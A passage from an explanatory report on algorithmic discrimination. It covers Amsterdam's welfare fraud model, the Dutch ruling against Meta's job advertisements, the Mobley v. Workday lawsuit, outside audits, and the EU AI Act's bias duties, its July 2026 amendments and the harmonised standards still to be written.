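| Wrongly flagged, of those who had done nothing wrong | 43.9% | 25.9% |

The second measure suggests bias against Dutch applicants, and the other three suggest bias against non-Dutch applicants. The city chose the third, the *false positive share*, because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly across groups. This measure is also easier to calculate, because a city doesn't need to check the applications that the model let through.

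However, equal false positive shares do not give blameless people equal treatment. The table implies that the city's staff judged 60 per cent of the non-Dutch applications and 47 per cent of the Dutch ones to deserve investigation, so a smaller share of the non-Dutch applicants counted as blameless. If both groups had the same false positive share, a blameless non-Dutch applicant would still be about 31 per cent more likely than a blameless Dutch one to face an investigation. The 60 and 47 per cent figures are uncertain, because the labels came from past investigations and the city admitted that its staff had applied them subjectively.

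The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Experts re-examined the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The model wrongly flagged people without Dutch citizenship 30 per cent more often than Dutch citizens, and people with a non-Western nationality almost twice as often as people with a Western one. Overall it was more biased than the caseworkers, who wrongly investigated women more often than men, and apparently Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones.

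Amsterdam then retrained the model with a form of Reweighing, correcting only for nationality. The gap in false positive share between Western and non-Western applicants almost disappeared. The model already wrongly flagged full-time parents more often than other people, and this gap widened after the retraining. In its public register of algorithms, the city nevertheless wrote that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process on almost all sensitive characteristics.

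From June to August 2023 the repaired model screened every new application, and this time investigators acted on the results. The model wrongly flagged women 22 per cent more often than men, and Dutch applicants more often than non-Dutch ones. For most characteristics, the bias was now the reverse of the original model's. The model also failed at its main task, as investigations increased but were hardly more likely than before to find a real problem. In late November 2023 the city announced that it would shelve the project.

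Lighthouse Reports attributes the extra investigations to a threshold that was too low. Staff had labelled more than half of the training cases as worth investigating, but in normal work they flagged only about 7 per cent of welfare recipients. If half of the training cases and 7 per cent of real applications deserve investigation, and the two sets are otherwise alike, a score of 0.56 corresponds to about a 9 per cent chance that a real application deserves investigation. The score means odds of 0.56 to 0.44, or 1.27, among the training cases, and multiplying by 7/93 to adjust for the lower rate among real applications gives odds of 0.096. The city could have corrected this by raising the threshold.

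The reversal between groups is harder to explain. Different people may have applied in 2023, investigators may have judged them differently, or some of the change may be chance, since the pilot lasted only three months. The city also replaced the caseworkers' screening entirely, so nobody knows how caseworkers would have treated the same applicants.

Lighthouse Reports overstates the theorems when it describes trade-offs between fairness measures as mathematically guaranteed. The theorems do not imply that every improvement on one measure worsens another. For example, if the original model had flagged fewer blameless non-Dutch applicants, three of the four gaps in the table would have narrowed and only the second would have widened.

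### Facebook's job advertisements

On 18 February 2025 the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights, the Dutch equality body, found that Meta had discriminated by sex in how Facebook showed job advertisements to users in the Netherlands. The Clara Wichmann Foundation, a Dutch women's rights group, brought the complaint with Global Witness, a campaign organisation that had tested the system from outside.

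Global Witness placed advertisements for real jobs on Facebook in several countries in 2022 and 2023. According to MediaLaws' *Impact of Meta's policy changes on gender-based discrimination in its advertising model*, men made up 90.9 per cent of the people who saw advertisements for stereotypically male jobs, such as mechanic. Women made up 78.6 per cent of those who saw advertisements for stereotypically female jobs, such as preschool teacher.

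These results created a presumption of discrimination, which Meta had to rebut. Meta acknowledged that its algorithm could use data on gender, and it did not refute the claim that this could reinforce stereotypes. The institute concluded that Meta had discriminated indirectly, meaning that a seemingly neutral rule had put one sex at a disadvantage. According to Dotto's CNN report, *Facebook enables gender discrimination in job ads, European human rights body rules*, Meta should have monitored and adjusted the algorithm.

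Meta has said that it does not let advertisers target job advertisements by gender. This does not address the finding, because the algorithm chooses who sees an advertisement after the advertiser has set it up, and it learns from what users click. Suppose Facebook first shows an advertisement for a mechanic's job to 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and 30 men and 10 women click on it. Although women are a quarter of those who clicked, an algorithm that always picks the user most likely to click, and has little information about users except their sex, will show the advertisement only to men from then on.

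The fault therefore lies in what Meta set the algorithm to maximise, in the click data, and in the lack of monitoring, though the outside test could not show how much each contributed. The test does make two other explanations unlikely. If Facebook had more male users, or if other advertisers were outbidding employers for women's attention, both kinds of advertisement should have reached mostly men, but the preschool job advertisements reached mostly women.

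The institute's opinions are not legally binding. After the decision, the two organisations were considering their next steps and offered to work with Meta on a fairer system.

### Mobley v. Workday

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, sued Workday in February 2023. He says he has applied for more than 100 jobs since 2017 at companies that use Workday's recruiting software and been rejected every time. He submitted one application at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later. He and the other plaintiffs argue that the software learns from employers' current staff and so reproduces existing biases, which Workday disputes.

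A run of 100 rejections is weaker evidence of discrimination than it seems. Columbus' BIN 1230 (2026), in *Black Job Seekers Allege Workday's AI Hiring Tools Discriminate, Seek Class Action*, reports the plaintiffs' figures of more than 356 million applications and 27 million job offers through Workday in 2024, or about 13 applications per offer. At that average rate, a person would have about a 1 in 2,700 chance of getting no offers from 100 applications. But applicants' real chances vary widely, millions of people apply, and those with the longest runs of rejection are the most likely to sue.

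Workday says it only supplies software and that its customers decide whom to reject. One of the disputed features, Candidate Skills Match, compares the skills in an application with those in the job posting and gives the employer a rating such as "strong", "good", "fair" or "low". Customers can switch this feature off or ignore it.

Judge Rita Lin has so far ruled on whether the case may proceed and who may join it. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), she held that American discrimination law can apply to Workday as an "agent" of the employers, because they had allegedly delegated rejecting or advancing candidates to it. She found that it made no difference whether a person or a program did the screening. To test Workday's position, she imagined a vendor whose tool secretly screens out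 graduates of historically black colleges. The employers would not be liable for intentional discrimination because they would not know about it, so if the vendor were not liable either, nobody would be. However, she dismissed the claim that Workday had intentionally discriminated, as Midpage's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc* records.

The remaining claim was *disparate impact*, the American counterpart of indirect discrimination. A plaintiff has to show a significant disparity, identify a specific practice and prove that the practice caused the disparity. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (2025) allowed Mobley to invite other applicants over 40 to join his age claim. Workday had objected that employers use its tools in different ways. Lin replied that all these applicants share the question of whether the system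 itself disadvantages older applicants.

As Workday argues, the harm depends on how each employer uses the ratings. Suppose the software rates 30 per cent of younger applicants and 24 per cent of older ones "strong", and 80 and 78 per cent respectively "good" or better. If recruiters at one employer read only the "strong" applications, older applicants get through at four-fifths the rate of younger ones. If recruiters at another read everything rated "good" or better, the rates are almost equal. But anyone with access to the ratings could test them for all employers together.

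In June 2026 Lin let most of an amended complaint go ahead. Claims Journal's *Workday Must Face California Lawsuit Over AI Bias in Job Screening Tools* (2026) reports that California law can cover applicants and jobs outside the state, because Workday allegedly took part in the discrimination from its California headquarters. Lin also kept a claim that the software can treat employment gaps as a proxy for disability, but she did not decide whether that claim is sound. According to *The Class Action Weekly Wire*, a podcast by the law firm Duane Morris, Workday had objected only that the plaintiffs were not entitled to add the claim at that stage.

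Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) summarises the latest filings, dated 10 November 2026. Workday opposes the plaintiffs' request to represent potentially millions of applicants, and wants to break up the age group, which more than 15,000 people have joined. It says there is no evidence that its AI features scored the overwhelming majority of them. It adds that the plaintiffs' expert did not analyse age, because the data exchanged by the parties does not include it, and gave no opinion on causation.

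Workday also points out that applicants describe the same outcomes, rejection or silence, at 112 employers that had switched on a disputed feature and at nearly 500 that had not. A rejection therefore does not prove that the AI scored the applicant, but the features may still have had an effect. People join such a lawsuit after being rejected, so their accounts will be similar whatever the software did. A better test would compare the success rates of older and younger applicants at the same employers before and after they switched a feature on.

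Lin will hear both motions on 9 March 2027. No court has yet decided whether any of the features disadvantages a protected group, whether they scored particular applicants, or whether Workday really acted as the employers' agent. There may therefore be no fault, and if there is one, it could lie in the training data, the ratings, an employer's settings or the recruiters' habits.

### Would tests before release have found the problems?

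Amsterdam's model would have passed the test that Themis automates, because none of its 15 inputs was a protected attribute. Group measures did reveal the first model's bias before it affected anyone, and Reweighing removed most of the measured bias.

But those measures did not predict what the repaired model would do in the pilot. Laboratory experiments on bias mitigation would probably have missed this too, since they usually train and test on random parts of the same dataset, which describe the same population. The city could have run the repaired model in the background on new applications while caseworkers still made the decisions. It had done something similar with the first model, but Lighthouse Reports describes no such trial of the repaired one. A trial would have taken extra staff time, but it could have exposed the new biases without needlessly investigating anyone, and it would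 have kept the comparison with human screening.

Meta could have found the skew in its job advertisements by counting the men and women who saw each one. It could not have relied on a test before release, because the algorithm keeps learning from clicks. A causal test could detect whether the algorithm directly uses a user's recorded sex, but it would miss whatever the algorithm infers about sex from past behaviour.

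A paired test could check Workday's ratings for age bias. A tester would submit the same résumé with graduation dates of 1995 and 2015 and see whether the rating differs, for example "good" for one and "strong" for the other. Applicants cannot easily run this test because employers send them a rejection or no reply, not the rating. Workday says that it tests its products rigorously and that they look only at qualifications, not at age or race. Graduation dates or gaps in employment could still act as proxies.

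When many employers use the same software, an applicant can be less likely to get any interview, even if each rating passes a fairness test. Suppose an applicant has a 10 per cent chance of an interview at each of 20 employers. If the employers decide independently, the chance of at least one interview is 88 per cent. If one shared score decides every application, the chance remains 10 per cent. Workday's case would fall between the two, because the software compares each application with a different job posting. Testing one rating at a time cannot detect this effect, just as testing single components misses the faults that Dwork and Ilvento studied.

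### What outside investigators can establish

Global Witness did not need Meta's cooperation, because anyone can buy an advertisement. This kind of audit measures how the whole system affects real people, including effects of the surrounding process that a test of the model would miss. Its findings apply only to the system at the time of the audit, since the company can change the algorithm the next day. Investigators who see only the results also have little evidence about the cause.

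Access to the model allows more precise experiments. In Rotterdam, journalists obtained the city's welfare fraud model and ran it on anonymised data, changing the characteristics of the people it scored. Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes (2025) report that a non-Dutch mother in financial difficulty had one of the highest-risk profiles, and that the risk rose further if she was young and spoke little Dutch. This kind of test shows how the model scores a given kind of person, but not how many such people the city investigated.

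Investigating a deployed system requires data on real outcomes, but data protection law often prevents investigators from seeing individual records. Amsterdam therefore ran the journalists' analyses itself and returned only totals, which the journalists had to trust. When the city repeated parts of its work, it could not recreate the original split between training and test data, and some figures differed from those in its own bias report by more than rounding could explain. The journalists saw no sign that anyone had altered the numbers, and the conclusions stayed the same.

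Other investigators get much less information. When Amnesty International studied Denmark's welfare algorithms between 2022 and 2024, the contractor NNIT cited confidentiality and declined to describe its contracts, according to an account published by the Global Investigative Journalism Network (GIJN).

Unlike an audit, a court can compel disclosure and decide who is legally responsible. But litigation is slow, and more than four years will have passed between Mobley's first complaint and the hearing in March 2027. Early rulings are also easy to misread as findings of fact, because a judge considering a motion to dismiss assumes that the plaintiff's allegations are true and decides only whether they would amount to a plausible claim. A court also cannot compel disclosure of data that nobody collected. If Workday's records contain no ages, the plaintiffs will have to get them elsewhere or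 estimate them, for instance from graduation dates.

### How common the problem is

Individual cases cannot show what share of deployed systems discriminate, because investigators look where they suspect a problem or can get documents. Amsterdam may be unusual in having tested its model for bias. Rotterdam told Lighthouse Reports that it had never run code to check whether its model flagged vulnerable groups disproportionately, and France's social security agency confirmed that it had never audited its model for bias. Lawsuits are also a poor guide to how common discrimination is. Surveys cited by Claims Journal found that more than 80 per cent of American employers use AI tools in hiring, but few applicants have sued, perhaps because many do not know that a program screened them.

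A better estimate would require a study that applied the same fairness measures to the operating records of many systems, and no such study appears to exist. The closest substitute is *How is fairness measured in practice?*, a literature review by Putman, Lewis and Rudoler. They found 329 articles, published between 2015 and March 2025, that assessed a predictive algorithm on real-world data. The algorithms did not have to be in use, so an article about a model trained on old court records for an experiment would qualify.

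Putman and colleagues also divided the number of fairness articles by the number of all articles on predictive algorithms, which the four reviews of software fairness did not do. This share rose from year to year, so general growth in machine learning research does not explain all of the growth in fairness research, at least across the disciplines they searched. In 2024, the share was still fewer than 50 articles in every 100,000.

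Of the 312 articles that analysed or discussed fairness, 275 compared one algorithm with another and 29 made no comparison. Only eight compared an algorithm with human decisions on the same task, which is the comparison a city needs when deciding whether to replace its caseworkers with an algorithm.

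## What the EU AI Act requires on bias

Amsterdam voluntarily tested its welfare model for bias, while Rotterdam and the French social security agency ran no such tests. European law already forbade discrimination by software, but it is enforced mostly through complaints made after the harm has occurred. The AI Act, which the European Union adopted in June 2024, adds earlier duties. Companies that supply software for certain sensitive uses must check it for bias before they release it. Most of these duties do not apply yet because the EU postponed them in July 2026.

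### Direct and indirect discrimination

Four directives from 2000 to 2006 contain most of the EU's non-discrimination law. One covers race and ethnic origin at work and in social protection, education, and goods and services. Two cover sex, one at work and the other in goods and services. The fourth covers religion, disability, age and sexual orientation, but only at work. A bank that turns down older borrowers because of their age therefore breaks none of the four, although national law may forbid it.

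*Direct discrimination* means treating someone less favourably than another person in a comparable situation because of a protected attribute. A screening program that deducts points from women does this, even if its designers did not intend it to. The law allows only limited exceptions, such as when a job genuinely requires a person of one sex, though the exceptions for age are wider.

*Indirect discrimination* occurs when a seemingly neutral rule puts people with a protected attribute at a particular disadvantage, unless whoever applies the rule can show that it is an appropriate and necessary way to achieve a legitimate aim. In the Bilka case (1986), a German department store gave part-time staff a company pension only if they had worked full time for at least 15 years. The EU's Court of Justice held that this condition was unlawful if it affected far more women than men, unless the store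 had objective reasons unrelated to sex.

These two concepts roughly resemble the individual and group tests of software fairness. If changing only an applicant's sex changes the decision, that is strong evidence of direct discrimination. A gap in approval rates may point to indirect discrimination. But in the Dekker case (1990) the Court held that refusing to hire a woman because she is pregnant is direct discrimination, since employers can refuse only women for that reason. A program that never receives an applicant's sex but marks down applicants who mention maternity leave might therefore discriminate directly, even though its causal discrimination score for sex is zero.

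Once a complainant has shown facts that suggest discrimination, the other side has to disprove it, as Meta had to after Global Witness's audit.

### Which software the Act covers

The AI Act sorts systems mainly by their use:

- It bans a few practices, such as inferring people's race from their faces in order to categorise them.
- High-risk uses are legal, but suppliers must meet strict requirements.
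- Some other systems, including chatbots and image generators, carry mainly duties of disclosure.
- Most remaining software, such as spam filters, has almost no duties under the Act.

A system can be high-risk in two ways. It may serve a purpose listed in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Annex III*, which includes recruitment, credit scoring, exam marking, welfare benefits and policing. Or it may be part of a product that already has its own EU safety rules, such as a medical device.

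The Act divides responsibility mainly between providers and deployers. A *provider* develops a system, or has someone else develop it, and puts it on the market or into service under its own name, while a *deployer* uses the system professionally (definitions reproduced in Osborne Clarke, *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). If the employers in the Workday case were European, they would be deployers and Workday would be the provider. Amsterdam was both provider and deployer. The Act also binds suppliers outside the EU if someone uses their system's output inside it.

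It is unclear whether the Act covers software that follows hand-written rules. The Act defines an AI system as one that "infers" from its input how to generate an output, and a recital (an explanatory note in the preamble) excludes software that only carries out rules people have written. The St George's program might therefore fall outside the Act, even though admission to education is on the high-risk list. However, the 2026 amendments mention "expert and knowledge-based systems" among the types of AI that assessment bodies may examine. Non-discrimination law would apply to the program whether or not the Act does.

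The European Commission's *Employment* page gives examples of recruitment software that is and isn't high-risk. A tool that ranks applicants is high-risk even if recruiters can overrule it, because the ranking is a primary input to their decision. Software that chooses which social media users see a job advertisement is also high-risk, so Facebook's would probably qualify. Matching software is high-risk when an employment agency uses it to suggest vacancies, but out of scope when a jobseeker uses it for herself.

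Some recruitment software on the high-risk list is exempt because it does only a narrow or preparatory task. The Commission's examples include scheduling interviews and checking a professional licence against an official register. A program that audits past hiring decisions for bias, using anonymised records, is also exempt. A listed system that profiles individuals cannot use the exemption, according to *High risk AI systems*, a guide by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. Adding a human reviewer does not by itself change the classification, according to the Commission's draft guidelines as reported in McCann FitzGerald's *Employment Spotlight*. Workday's argument that its customers make the decisions would therefore not take a ranking tool out of the high-risk category.

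### What providers must do before release

The European Commission's *Article 9* page describes a provider's duty to manage risk. The provider must identify the risks its system poses to health, safety and fundamental rights, including risks from foreseeable misuse, and reduce them as far as technically feasible, until it can judge the remaining risk acceptable. It must repeat this throughout the system's life, using data collected after the sale.

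Article 9 requires providers to test a system before release, against "prior defined metrics and probabilistic thresholds" that suit its purpose. Only two or three of the 26 practitioners interviewed used explicit fairness measures, so this would be a real change in practice. It would also give testers the written requirement that many of them lack. However, Article 9 doesn't specify a metric or threshold, and the provider judges what risk is acceptable.

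The data rules are on the European Commission's *Article 10* page. Article 10(2)(f) requires providers to examine their training, validation and testing data for biases likely to harm health, safety or fundamental rights, or to lead to illegal discrimination. Under Article 10(2)(g), they must take appropriate measures to detect, prevent and mitigate the biases they identify. If a system involves no training, these rules apply only to its testing data.

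Another item in the same list, which may matter as much, requires providers to examine their assumptions about what the data "are supposed to measure and represent". For example, a developer who trained a program on gradings by the St George's panel would have to ask whether those gradings measured merit.

Article 10(3) requires data that are relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors. Their statistical properties must also suit the people deployers will use the system on. Article 10(4) requires the data to take into account the setting in which the system will be used, so a provider that trains a face recognition system on American photographs and sells it in Portugal must account for differences between the two settings.

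Representative data can help a classifier judge a small group more accurately, but they do not make its decisions equal across groups. For example, the lender whose two groups had different base rates received equal numbers of applicants from each but approved them at different rates. If past discrimination lowered one group's incomes, a representative dataset will include those lower incomes.

According to the European Commission's *Article 15* page, providers must also tell deployers how accurate the system is and how they measured it. The Act's rules on instructions for use also require providers to report the system's performance for specific groups, but only "when appropriate". A provider that considers a breakdown by sex inappropriate could therefore give deployers an overall accuracy figure without one.

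### Feedback loops and impact assessments

Some bias develops only once a system is in use. Article 15(4) requires providers of systems that continue to learn after release to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs become the inputs for later decisions. *Accuracy, Robustness and Cybersecurity*, from aai-institute, gives the example of a hiring assistant whose own output later serves as training data.

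Suppose such an assistant passes equally qualified women at 90 per cent of the men's rate, and the recruiter who reads its shortlist has a bias of the same size. Women are then hired at 81 per cent of the men's rate. If the assistant is retrained on those hires and reproduces their pattern, it will pass women at 81 per cent of the men's rate, and the recruiter's decisions will lower their hiring rate to 73 per cent of the men's. Another round lowers it to 66 per cent. The gap widens even though the recruiter's bias stays the same, because each retraining adds that bias to the assistant's.

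Article 15(4) describes systems like Facebook's advertising algorithm, which learns from clicks. It is less clear whether the article covers a program that stays fixed between yearly retrainings. Article 10(2)(f) partly fills this gap by requiring providers to examine data for bias "especially where data outputs influence inputs for future operations".

Certain deployers have a duty of their own. Before first using a listed high-risk system, they must carry out a *fundamental rights impact assessment*. According to the European Commission's *Article 27* page, they describe how and how often they will use the system, who is likely to be affected, what specific harms those people face, how humans will oversee the system and what happens if something goes wrong. They then send the results to the national regulator. The duty depends on who the deployer is, as these examples show:

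| Deployer and use | Assessment required? |
|---|---|
| City screening welfare applications | Yes |
| Ministry ranking job applicants | Yes |
| Private company ranking job applicants | No |
| Bank scoring private borrowers | Yes |
| Insurer pricing health insurance | Yes |

The European Commission's *Recital 96* page links the Article 27 assessment to public services and services such as banking and insurance. But a rejected job applicant faces the same risk from the same software whether the employer is a ministry or a private company. The assessment is also descriptive, since Article 27 requires a city to name the groups at risk but not to measure how the system treats them.

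### General-purpose models

A general-purpose model is one that can do many tasks, such as the large language models behind chatbots. Its provider must document the model, give information to companies that build on it, respect copyright and publish a summary of the training content. The documentation includes methods for detecting "identifiable biases", where applicable. Providers of the most powerful models must also evaluate them and reduce *systemic risks*, meaning large-scale risks.

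None of this requires a test like those for job references or generated code. But if a company builds recruitment software on a language model, the software is a high-risk system and its provider has the full set of duties. That provider may know little about the model's training data. The 2026 amendments require a written agreement in which suppliers of such models promise to give the provider the information and technical access it needs to comply.

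### What changed in July 2026

*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, took effect on 27 July 2026, six days before the duties for listed high-risk uses were due to start. It delayed those duties by sixteen months, to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, it moved the date from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028.

Systems already on the market when the duties start are exempt until their design changes significantly. The exemption covers a whole type and model. If a provider sells one copy of a recruitment program in November 2027, it can keep selling the same program after the duties start without meeting them. Neither the amended article nor its recital specifies whether retraining on new data counts as a significant change. The exemption ends on 2 August 2030 for systems intended for public authorities.

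The regulation also rewrote the rule on sensitive data. EU data protection law generally forbids organisations to process *special categories* of personal data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Article 10(5) of the original Act made an exception for providers of high-risk systems that needed such data to find and correct bias. Article 4a replaces it and extends the exception to deployers, and to providers of any other AI system or model. An organisation has to meet six conditions, on top of ordinary data protection law:

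1. It cannot do the job effectively with other data, including synthetic or anonymised data.
2. It limits re-use of the data and protects them with state-of-the-art measures, such as replacing names with codes.
3. It controls and documents access, so that only authorised people bound by confidentiality see the data.
4. It does not pass the data to other parties or let them have access.
5. It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
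6. It records why it needed these data and why other data would not have been enough.

The processing must also be "strictly necessary". For the organisations that Article 4a newly covers, the bias must be likely to harm health or safety, damage fundamental rights or lead to illegal discrimination. The article permits them to do this processing but expressly does not oblige them to look for bias. Providers of high-risk systems will still have that obligation under Article 10. They can already use Article 4a to prepare, because that part of the Act is in force.

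Sex and age are not special categories, so a company does not need Article 4a to compare men with women or older applicants with younger ones, but ordinary data protection law still applies.

Another amendment changes how equality bodies, such as the Dutch institute that ruled on Facebook, can request the documents that companies keep under the Act. They now have to ask the national regulator, which obtains the documents from the provider or deployer if necessary. The European Commission told member states in its *AI Omnibus Q&A session* (2026) that equality bodies could not enforce these requests themselves under the proposed article, but would keep any stronger powers they have under other laws.

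### The duties applied to recruitment software

Suppose a company plans to sell, from January 2028, a program that ranks applicants for warehouse jobs. It has 20,000 past applications from several employers, each marked "hired" or "not hired".

1. **Classify the system.** Ranking applicants is a listed use, and the program profiles them, so the company cannot claim the exemption. It could claim one for a separate tool that only schedules interviews.

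2. **Choose metrics and thresholds.** The company might require that the share of suitable applicants who reach a recruiter differ by no more than ten percentage points between men and women, and between older and younger people. It has to decide this before testing. Employers will read different shares of the ranking, as Workday's customers may do, so the company should test several cut-offs.

3. **Question the labels.** "Hired" records what recruiters decided, which is not the same as who could do the work. The company could ask independent reviewers to assess a sample of the rejected applicants again.

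4. **Check who is in the data.** Suppose 600 of the 20,000 applications (3 per cent) came from people over 55, but the company's future customers expect 15 per cent. If the company keeps a fifth of the data for testing, it will have about 120 older applicants there. If a quarter of them are suitable, it will have 30 on whom to measure the program's success rate. With a true rate of 80 per cent, the margin of error is about 14 points, which is wider than the permitted gap. Reducing it to five points takes about 250 suitable older applicants, or 1,000 older applicants in the test data alone. The company does not have that many, so it has to collect more.

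5. **Look for other kinds of bias.** For ethnic origin, the company can start with invented CVs that differ only in the applicant's name. This requires no sensitive data about real people. But it will not reveal proxies such as a postcode or a foreign school. To measure their effect, the company needs to know the ethnic origin of real applicants, and this is where Article 4a applies.

6. **Correct the bias and test again.** Reweighing leaves a single rule for all new applicants. Reject option classification treats the groups differently, so it carries more legal risk. In the Kalanke case (1995), the Court of Justice rejected a rule in Bremen that automatically preferred women to equally qualified men where women were under-represented. Two years later, in Marschall, it accepted a similar rule that let the employer make exceptions for individual men.

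7. **Document and declare.** The company writes the technical documentation and the instructions for use, registers the program in an EU database and declares that it complies. For recruitment software it makes this assessment itself. Among the listed uses, only certain biometric systems may need an outside body.

8. **Keep watching.** After the sale, the company collects data on how the program performs. Before retraining it on its customers' new hires, the company has to consider whether those hires reflect the program's own earlier rankings.

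The employer has a smaller role. It must follow the system's instructions for use, make sure any input data it controls suit the system's purpose, and tell applicants it uses the system. A rejected applicant can complain to the regulator and may be entitled to an explanation of the decision. Eduverse's *Artificial Intelligence Act (Regulation (EU) 2024/1689)* puts the maximum fine for breaking most of these duties at €15 million or 3 per cent of worldwide turnover.

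Step 5 is likely to be the hardest. Article 4a allows the company to use data on ethnic origin, but most application forms do not ask for it. An employer could invite applicants to provide it voluntarily, but those who do may differ from those who don't. If the employer collects this data to detect bias, the fourth condition, read literally, also stops it from passing the data to the software company. The employer would then have to run the test itself, which the Act has allowed only since the amendment extended the exception to deployers. Because of the fifth condition, a company that tests every year may have to collect the data again each time.

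### Legal tests and fairness metrics

A company can follow all these steps and still not know whether a court would call its program discriminatory, because the Act does not define bias and EU non-discrimination law sets no general limit on how large a gap between groups may be.

The Seymour-Smith case shows how courts assess statistical differences between groups. British employees had to work for the same employer for two years before they could claim unfair dismissal, and in 1985 about 77.4 per cent of men and 68.9 per cent of women met this condition. In 1999 the Court of Justice thought the difference did not appear considerable, but added that a smaller gap could be enough if it persisted over a long period. It left the decision to the British courts. A year later, a majority of the House of Lords found the gap large enough because it had persisted, but also found the rule justified.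 A tester using a ten-point threshold would have passed the rule because the gap was 8.5 points, without considering how long the gap had lasted or the reason for the rule.

Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2021) reviewed the Court's case law in *Why Fairness Cannot Be Automated* and found that judges decide case by case which groups to compare, how much disadvantage is too much and what evidence to accept. They concluded that no metric can replace this judgement, but recommended *conditional demographic disparity* as a common starting point. This metric compares a group's share of the rejected with its share of the accepted, among people who are alike in relevant respects. A judge would use the figure as evidence and then consider whether the disparity is justified.

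In *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law*, Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2023) compared fairness metrics with the Court's reasoning. They found that both often rest on unstated moral assumptions, and warned against treating the law as a decision tree. Under statistical parity, for example, every difference in outcomes is a problem, whereas a court will accept some differences if there is a good enough reason for them.

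Engineering evidence can still help with justification. An employer has to show that its program is necessary, which is difficult if an equally accurate program would disadvantage fewer people. Methods such as FairRF produce this comparison. A company that had seen a fairer, equally accurate version but released the original would have trouble arguing that the wider gap was necessary.

The Act's high-risk duties apply to a whole system in its intended setting, while most papers test a model on a commonly used dataset. A provider will therefore find many published methods for assessing the model, but very few for assessing the rest of the system and its setting.

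Meding (2025) finds in *It's complicated* that most of the Act's rules on discrimination concern only high-risk systems. The Act regulates both the input data and the outputs of these systems, but not always consistently, and Meding questions whether some requirements are computationally feasible. He finds the rules for general-purpose models less specific and recommends more precise methods of auditing and testing.

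The Act, with good reason, does not prescribe a single metric. The measures can conflict, and the one that matters most for a loan may be wrong for a welfare investigation. But this also lets a provider choose a measure on which its product looks good. In Amsterdam, even the direction of the bias depended on the measure chosen. Article 9 requires providers to choose their metrics in advance, so they cannot pick the most flattering one after seeing the results, but they can still choose a weak one at the start. Harmonised standards, the technical standards that European bodies write at the Commission's request, could narrow the choice.

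### The argument over sensitive data

The case for Article 4a is that an organisation cannot compare groups without knowing who belongs to them, as Britain's Commission for Racial Equality recognised in 1988. The recitals of the 2026 regulation add that bias can arise from a deployer's actions and in systems that are not high-risk, such as tools that assess applications for public permits. Under the original Act, a city that bought such a tool could not have used the exception to check it for bias.

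Critics worry about what else may happen to the data. BEUC, which represents European consumer organisations, argues in *Upholding consumer protections in the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) that bias detection should not become a general reason for processing more sensitive data. A database of applicants' religion or health can leak, or an employer can misuse it, and the people in it may gain nothing from the test. The Commission has confirmed to member states that police forces that supply or use AI can also rely on the exception.

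The European Data Protection Board and the European Data Protection Supervisor, the EU's two data protection authorities, delivered a joint opinion on the proposal on 20 January 2026 and published it the next day, according to Mondaq. The version then under discussion would have let the newly covered organisations process sensitive data where "necessary and proportionate". The final law requires strict necessity, as it does for providers of high-risk systems.

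Extending the exception to deployers of high-risk systems seems justified, because discrimination often depends on how an employer or a city uses a system, and only they have the records. The case is weaker for the many systems that are not high-risk. Organisations have no duty to look for bias in those systems, so the public may bear the privacy risk with no assurance of a serious test. Much will depend on how strictly regulators apply the first condition. Paired tests with invented people can find some kinds of discrimination without any sensitive data, and a company that has not tried them can hardly claim that real data are strictly necessary.

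### The argument over the delay

The EU delayed the duties because the technical standards and the national authorities that are supposed to enforce the Act were behind schedule. According to the regulation's recitals, applying the duties in August 2026 anyway would have raised costs too much. With no standard to consult and no regulator to ask, a provider told to test against "appropriate" thresholds might spend heavily and still test against the wrong ones.

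By contrast, EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, opposes the amendments as a whole. Its *AI Omnibus analysis* (2026) argues that they weaken the Act, encourage industry lobbying and set a dangerous precedent for other digital laws. It also objects that the EU spent years negotiating the Act and then reopened it before most of it had been tried.

The sixteen-month delay matters more because existing systems are exempt. Providers have longer to release products that may never have to meet the requirements, and they have a reason to release them before December 2027. A private employer could still be using such a product in the 2030s. The effect will be smaller if regulators treat retraining as a significant change, because most recruitment models eventually need new data.

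Discrimination remains illegal in the meantime. The Dutch institute reached its finding against Meta without relying on the AI Act's high-risk duties, and data protection law already limits some fully automated decisions. But to use these laws, a rejected applicant must first suspect discrimination and then find evidence of it, and until December 2027 the Act does not require the company that built the software to look for that evidence.

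## Technical standards and the Act's influence on research

From December 2027, the AI Act will require companies that sell recruitment software in the EU to take "appropriate measures" against bias. The Act does not specify those measures, but the European Commission expects technical standards to do so. In May 2023, the Commission asked CEN and CENELEC, two organisations whose members are national standards bodies such as Germany's DIN, to write the standards. The two organisations missed deadlines in April and August 2025, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

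### How a standard protects a provider

Once the Commission has assessed a *harmonised standard* and cited it in the Official Journal, a provider that follows it gets a *presumption of conformity*. Regulators must assume that the system meets the legal requirements the standard covers, unless they have evidence that it does not. A provider may use another method, but must then show that the method is good enough to meet those requirements.

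The presumption of conformity applies only to the legal requirements that the standard covers. An annex to the standard lists the requirements it aims to cover, as in CEN-CENELEC's *prEN 18286* (2025), a draft standard on quality management.

A document that contains only advice cannot give this protection. The JRC's *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief by researchers who mostly work at the Commission's Joint Research Centre, explains that a standard has to define requirements that someone can verify. Compare two invented clauses:

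- "Providers should consider whether the system treats groups fairly."
- "Before testing, the provider shall record which groups it will compare, the measure, the largest acceptable difference and its reasons. It shall test enough people to keep the margin of error below half that difference."

An assessor can do little with the first clause. Under the second, an employer's supplier that allows a gap of ten percentage points between the shares of qualified men and qualified women who reach a recruiter must measure that gap with a margin of error below five points. If about 80 per cent of each group reach a recruiter, this requires data on roughly 500 qualified men and 500 qualified women. The assessor can check the record and the sample size without deciding whether a ten-point gap is fair.

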